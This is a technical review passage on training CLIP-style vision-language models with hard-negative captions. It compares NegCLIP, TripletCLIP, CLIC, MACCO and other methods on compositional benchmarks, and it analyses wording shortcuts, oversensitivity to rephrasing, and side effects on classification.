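Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the method with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 that they fine-tuned on COCO for five passes. Training works in four steps:

1. A grammar tool exchanges two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in each caption. A caption about a horse eating and a zebra drinking can become one about a zebra eating and a horse drinking. A caption can have up to five swapped versions, and each pass uses one at random.
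2. The original CLIP finds the three most similar images for every image in the dataset. One of the three joins the batch, along with its caption and a swapped version of that caption.
3. The model compares all $N$ images in the batch with the $N$ true captions and the $N$ swapped ones. This gives a similarity matrix of $N$ rows and $2N$ columns, twice as wide as CLIP's.
4. The loss makes each image pick out its own caption among all $2N$.

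With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ with true caption $j$, and $s'_{ij}$ for its similarity with the swapped version of that caption, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s'_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The caption-to-image loss covers only the true captions, because a swapped caption has no matching image.

The table shows the accuracy on ARO, in per cent, of NegCLIP, the original CLIP and the control from the previous section, which was trained on COCO without hard negatives.

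| ARO test | Chance | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attribution | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

The paper's main text reports a gain on relations from 63% to 81%, but in the appendix 63% is the control's score and CLIP's is 59%. Either way, the hard negatives account for most of the gain on relations and all of the gain on order. A third of the smaller gain on attribution comes from fine-tuning on COCO alone.

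### Where the gains on relations come from

The 81% weights rare and common relations equally. The scores for the most common relations, and for one pair of opposites among the rarer ones, show a less even improvement:

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
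| wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| above | 269 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| below | 209 | 56 | 48 | 46 |

"Left" and "right" make up 65% of the cases, and NegCLIP still performs at chance on them. If every case counted equally, its accuracy on spatial relations would be about 55% instead of the 66% that the paper reports.

The big gains are on relations where common sense rules out the wrong caption, such as "a shirt wearing a man". Training did not improve results on "left" and "right", where both orders are equally plausible.

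NegCLIP got better at "in front of" and worse at "behind", and its scores on the two add up to 104%. Its scores on "above" and "below" add up to 106%. A model's scores on each pair would add up to about 100% if it ignored the preposition and always preferred the caption that names the same kind of thing first, such as the person before the tree, because it would be right for one preposition and wrong for its opposite.

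### Lowering the loss without the picture

NegCLIP's loss allows a shortcut of this kind because a swapped caption is always wrong in training. Suppose the text encoder learns to recognise swapped captions from their odd wording and lowers their similarity with every image by 0.03. If the two captions previously tied, they alone contributed a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is now

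$$\log\left(1+e^{-0.03/0.01}\right) \approx 0.05$$

Nearly all of the loss is gone, although the model has learned nothing about which animal is eating. The shortcut would also raise the model's scores on any test with one image and two captions, if the wrong captions are odd in the same way as the training negatives. ARO's wrong captions swap nouns or adjectives, as NegCLIP's training negatives do. A test with two images removes this advantage.

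Peleg and colleagues raise a similar objection to several later methods, including DAC, which trains on machine-written captions with hard negatives. These methods build negatives around categories such as colour and position, the same ones that ARO and SugarCrepe test.

Some of NegCLIP's gains may come from better matching of captions to images rather than from the wording alone, and a test with one image can't separate the two.

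### Later training methods

Giving each wrong caption its own picture would prevent a model from lowering its loss simply by penalizing unusual captions, whatever the image. TripletCLIP (Patel et al., 2024) uses a language model to write a wrong caption and an image generator to draw it. That caption is correct for the generated picture, so a fixed penalty on unusual captions would raise the loss for that picture.

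However, the language model mostly changes an object, attribute or relation in the caption, which introduces new words. A bag-of-words model can often tell the two captions apart, so the training does little to teach word order. The comparison by Peleg and colleagues fits this explanation. TripletCLIP raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's replaced words from 80.0% to 88.0%, but on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, which adds a second, reworded true caption for each image, it scored 43.4%, below CLIP's 45.7%. The model may also learn to pair generated pictures with machine-written captions by their style.

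FSC-CLIP, another 2024 method, adds hard negatives and a loss that aligns parts of the image with parts of the caption. It still scores a match by comparing pooled embeddings. Miranda and colleagues measured it at 85.1% on SugarCrepe, compared with 83.6% for NegCLIP.

Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, trains on pairs of images placed side by side. The first sentences of the two captions are joined to form the true caption. To make the hard negative, a program swaps a word in one sentence with a word in the other, usually of the same part of speech. If one photograph shows a white sink and the other a red bus, the negative might describe a red sink and a white bus.

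Swapping caption text between photographs has two advantages over swapping words within one caption. Any image can be paired with any other, so the number of possible negatives grows with the square of the dataset's size. The altered caption is also rarely still true of its image, while a swap within one caption often leaves it true. For example, "black and gray backpack" and "gray and black backpack" mean the same thing, but NegCLIP's training would count the second as wrong.

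CLIC also gives each joined picture four correct captions, including one with the two sentences in reverse order, and alternates this training with ordinary training on single images. The version trained on the RedCaps set of 850,000 images scored 61.5% on the swaps in SugarCrepe++. In an ablation on another dataset, a single-image version with the extra correct captions scored 60.2%, compared with 61.1% for the full method, so joining the images was not the main reason for the score. But the single-image version was much worse at finding captions for COCO photographs. It ranked the right caption in its top five 67.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the full method.

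In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (June 2026), Li, Huang and Tian present MACCO, a training method that uses a parser to find the phrases in a caption that express attributes and relations. It hides those words, and the model has to recover them from the image. It also hides the matching regions of the image, and the model has to restore the pixels from the caption. The researchers add small networks to make these predictions and discard them after training.

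MACCO raised CLIP's score on ARO's relations from 58.7% to 73.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same COCO data reached 64.3%. It doesn't need swapped captions, but its contrastive loss uses captions with hidden words as extra wrong answers. To reject a caption with "eating" hidden, a model only has to register that word, which a bag of words can do, so it doesn't learn who is eating what. On the spatial photographs of What's Up and two related sets, MACCO averaged 43.2% and NegCLIP 42.1%, compared with 41.7% for guessing.

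Pham and colleagues' method, C2LIP, matches images with short noun phrases and uses no hard negatives. They fine-tuned SigLIP on the same images and captions with and without their additions, so the comparison isolates the effect of those additions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 81.7% on SugarCrepe, and adding the noun-phrase loss raised it to 85.3%. The patch-level loss added only another 0.3 points, so something else, such as the base model, the data or the tests, must explain why noun phrases helped here but not in the experiment by Kargi and colleagues.

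C2LIP never trains on wrong captions made by a rule, so it has less opportunity to learn their wording. Its scores still don't rule out shortcuts, because the captioner that never sees the image did about as well on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes (78.4% against C2LIP's 78.8%) and better on swapped objects (74.4% against 67.3%). Pham and colleagues did not test C2LIP on items with two images.

### The transfer test

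Miranda and colleagues ran several retrained models on three tests that differ in how closely they resemble the training data. SugarCrepe and BiVLC use COCO photographs, as do most of the training sets, while BISCOR-CTRL uses rendered scenes.

They also fine-tuned CLIP themselves, once on ordinary COCO and once on TROHN-Img, a version of COCO that adds machine-generated wrong captions and a generated image for each. The table gives accuracy on SugarCrepe and Group Scores on the other two tests, in per cent.

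| Model | SugarCrepe, all | SugarCrepe, swaps | BiVLC, swaps | BISCOR-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO, no hard negatives | 81.0 | 68.9 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
| NegCLIP | 83.6 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| TripletCLIP | 82.6 | 71.9 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.1 | 77.6 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned on TROHN-Img | 85.5 | 72.0 | 27.9 | 1.9 |

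Fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives gave 8 of the 10.6 points that NegCLIP gained on SugarCrepe, although the two runs used different batch sizes and schedules, so the comparison is not exact. NegCLIP has a clearer lead on SugarCrepe's swaps, at 76.6% against 68.9%, but the text-only captioner scores about as well as NegCLIP on them.

NegCLIP gained 5 points (18 of 359 items) on BiVLC's swaps but scored slightly below the model trained without hard negatives. Random guessing would score between about 13% and 21% on a set this small, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

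The model trained on TROHN-Img did better, at 27.9%. Both its training set and BiVLC use generated pictures to illustrate the wrong captions, which may be part of the reason. When Miranda and colleagues trained Perception Encoder in the same way, its score on BiVLC's swaps rose from 13.4% to 43.7%, but its score on BISCOR-CTRL rose only from 8.5% to 9.8%.

No retrained version of CLIP scored above 2% on BISCOR-CTRL. The alignment transformer, trained on the same COCO photographs, reached 15.1% with frozen CLIP encoders, so the change from photographs to rendered solids does not fully explain the low scores. Miranda and colleagues conclude that comparing pooled vectors is the bottleneck.

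The near-zero Group Scores are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because offsets between near-identical images can keep these scores low even when a model gets better at choosing captions. Text Scores would show whether the retrained models' caption choices improved, but the researchers did not publish them.

Text Scores on Winoground show a similar pattern. Peleg and colleagues measured 31.2% for CLIP, 30.2% for NegCLIP and 30.7% for TripletCLIP. CLIC trained on RedCaps reached 32.2%, or four more correct items than CLIP.

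CLIC had a larger effect on CLIPS, a dual encoder pretrained with machine-written captions. CLIPS's Text Score rose from 36.2% to 41.7%, slightly above the 40.5% of the VladVA embeddings built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its Group Score rose from 12.5% to 15.2%, still below chance. But the same training on a different set of images gave a Text Score of only 37.5%, and CLIC's best result came from a model that was already good at swaps.

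### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

Training on hard negatives can also make a model too sensitive to wording, so that it rejects small caption changes that leave the meaning intact. Dumpala and colleagues built SugarCrepe++ to test for this, by requiring both the true caption and a reworded version of it to score higher than SugarCrepe's wrong caption.

The next table compares the two tests, using results from Peleg and colleagues, in per cent. All the models are versions of CLIP ViT-B/32.

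| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced words | SugarCrepe++, replaced words | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 56.4 |
| DAC | 89.4 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0 | 73.5 | 69.6 | 43.4 |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 84.8 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 61.5 |

DAC is the clearest case of oversensitivity. It has the best score on SugarCrepe's replaced words, but its score drops 36 points when a reworded true caption is added, while CLIP's drops 10. DAC scores at chance on swaps.

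NegCLIP kept much of its gain on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, scoring 11 points above CLIP. This suggests that it learned more than to penalise odd captions. However, a model that had learned only that would also keep part of its gain, because both correct captions are ordinary sentences.

CLIC lost the least from the added caption. In its ablation, hard negatives improved SugarCrepe scores but did not consistently improve SugarCrepe++ scores. Training on extra correct captions brought larger gains on SugarCrepe++, presumably because it taught the model which changes in wording to ignore. Pham and colleagues point out a weakness in CLIC's text encoder. When the test compares captions only with one another, CLIC trained on RedCaps scores 23.1% on swaps, below CLIP's 25.9% and NegCLIP's 44.8%.

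Salazar and colleagues measured lower SugarCrepe++ scores for the same CLIP model, so the figures in this table should not be set beside theirs.

Kamath and colleagues built another test of this kind in 2024, using what they call hard positives, which are true captions worded differently from the original. If the original caption is "brown grass" and the wrong one is "blue grass", the hard positive might be "chestnut grass". According to Li and colleagues, Kamath's team found that training on hard negatives can make models rank hard positives wrongly.

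Li and colleagues also ran this test on MACCO. With only the true and the wrong caption, MACCO scored 68.3% on replaced words, 5 points above CLIP. When the hard positive also had to beat the wrong caption, its lead fell to 1.3 points, with MACCO at 48.5% and CLIP at 47.2%. MACCO kept more of its lead on the swapped items, scoring 53.8% against CLIP's 49.7%. They did not include NegCLIP in this test.

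### Effects on search and classification

Retraining usually makes CLIP worse at classifying pictures. Peleg and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet at 63.3% for CLIP, 62.3% for CLIC trained on RedCaps, 60.9% for NegCLIP, 54.8% for TripletCLIP and 51.1% for DAC. Pham and colleagues found larger losses, with accuracy of 55.7% for NegCLIP and 45.9% for TripletCLIP.

Search results are harder to compare because NegCLIP trained on COCO, which is also a standard search test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a control with the same fine-tuning but no swapped captions. NegCLIP ranked the right COCO image first 41% of the time and the right caption first 56% of the time, compared with 42% and 59% for the control. NegCLIP's better scores on swapped captions thus did not come with better ordinary search.

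Methods that don't use swapped captions had smaller side effects. MACCO averaged 58.0% on eleven classification datasets, against 59.5% for CLIP and 57.9% for CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning, so the masking itself does not seem to have reduced accuracy. C2LIP lowered SigLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, while fine-tuning on the same data without the new losses lowered it only to 75.9%. In COCO search, C2LIP ranked a correct match in its top five 82.7% of the time, up from 78.9%.

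### What retraining implies for the cause

NegCLIP improved mainly on tests where the wrong captions resembled its training negatives or were implausible as text. If missing hard negatives were the whole problem, it should have improved on any test of swapped captions. The results still support a weaker version of this explanation, in which the training objective does little to reward learning word order and training on simple swaps teaches it too narrowly.

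The gains that do occur depend mostly on the text encoder. Peleg and colleagues trained CLIC with different parts of CLIP frozen and measured accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s swaps:

| What training could change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 45.7 |
| Image encoder only | 49.8 |
| Both encoders | 60.0 |
| Text encoder only | 61.1 |

Training the text encoder alone can help by adding information that the caption vectors lacked, or by moving information they already held into directions that the image vectors also use. Koishigarina and colleagues moved existing information this way with a matrix on synthetic scenes, so CLIC's result doesn't show that CLIP's text encoder lacked the information. The result does suggest that the image vectors already contained enough information for some improvement, unless the gain came from wording alone.

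A separate experiment by Pham and colleagues also suggests that retraining changes the image encoder little. C2LIP scored 6.8 points higher than SigLIP on SugarCrepe when tested by match score. When they built two LLaVA-style multimodal models, one with each image encoder, the one with C2LIP's scored only 0.4 points higher on SugarCrepe and 1.6 points higher on SugarCrepe++. Some of the 6.8-point gap must therefore come from the text encoder or from better alignment between the text and image encoders.

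The transfer test is the best evidence that comparing pooled vectors is at fault, because a model that scored patches and tokens learned something from the same photographs that carried over to rendered scenes. Pooled vectors can still capture binding, since the small dual encoders of Uselis and colleagues learned it from scratch.

Supporters of the training explanation can reply that fine-tuning is a weak test of what pretraining could do. NegCLIP trained on COCO, which has fewer than 600,000 captions, in batches of 1,024 pairs, while CLIP trained on 400 million pairs in batches of about 32,000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also chose NegCLIP's learning rate by its search accuracy on COCO, which doesn't favour larger changes in how the model represents a scene. They say they lacked the computing power to train from scratch, and they expect larger batches to bring further gains.

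This reply is reasonable, but more data may not help with relations if the captions are inconsistent. Kamath and colleagues found this when they tried to teach CLIP prepositions from four million web captions.

A fairer test would be to train a dual encoder from scratch on web-scale data in which every swapped caption has its own image. The encoder's Text Score on a set such as BISCOR-CTRL would show whether it had learned to match captions to scenes or only to recognise unlikely sentences.
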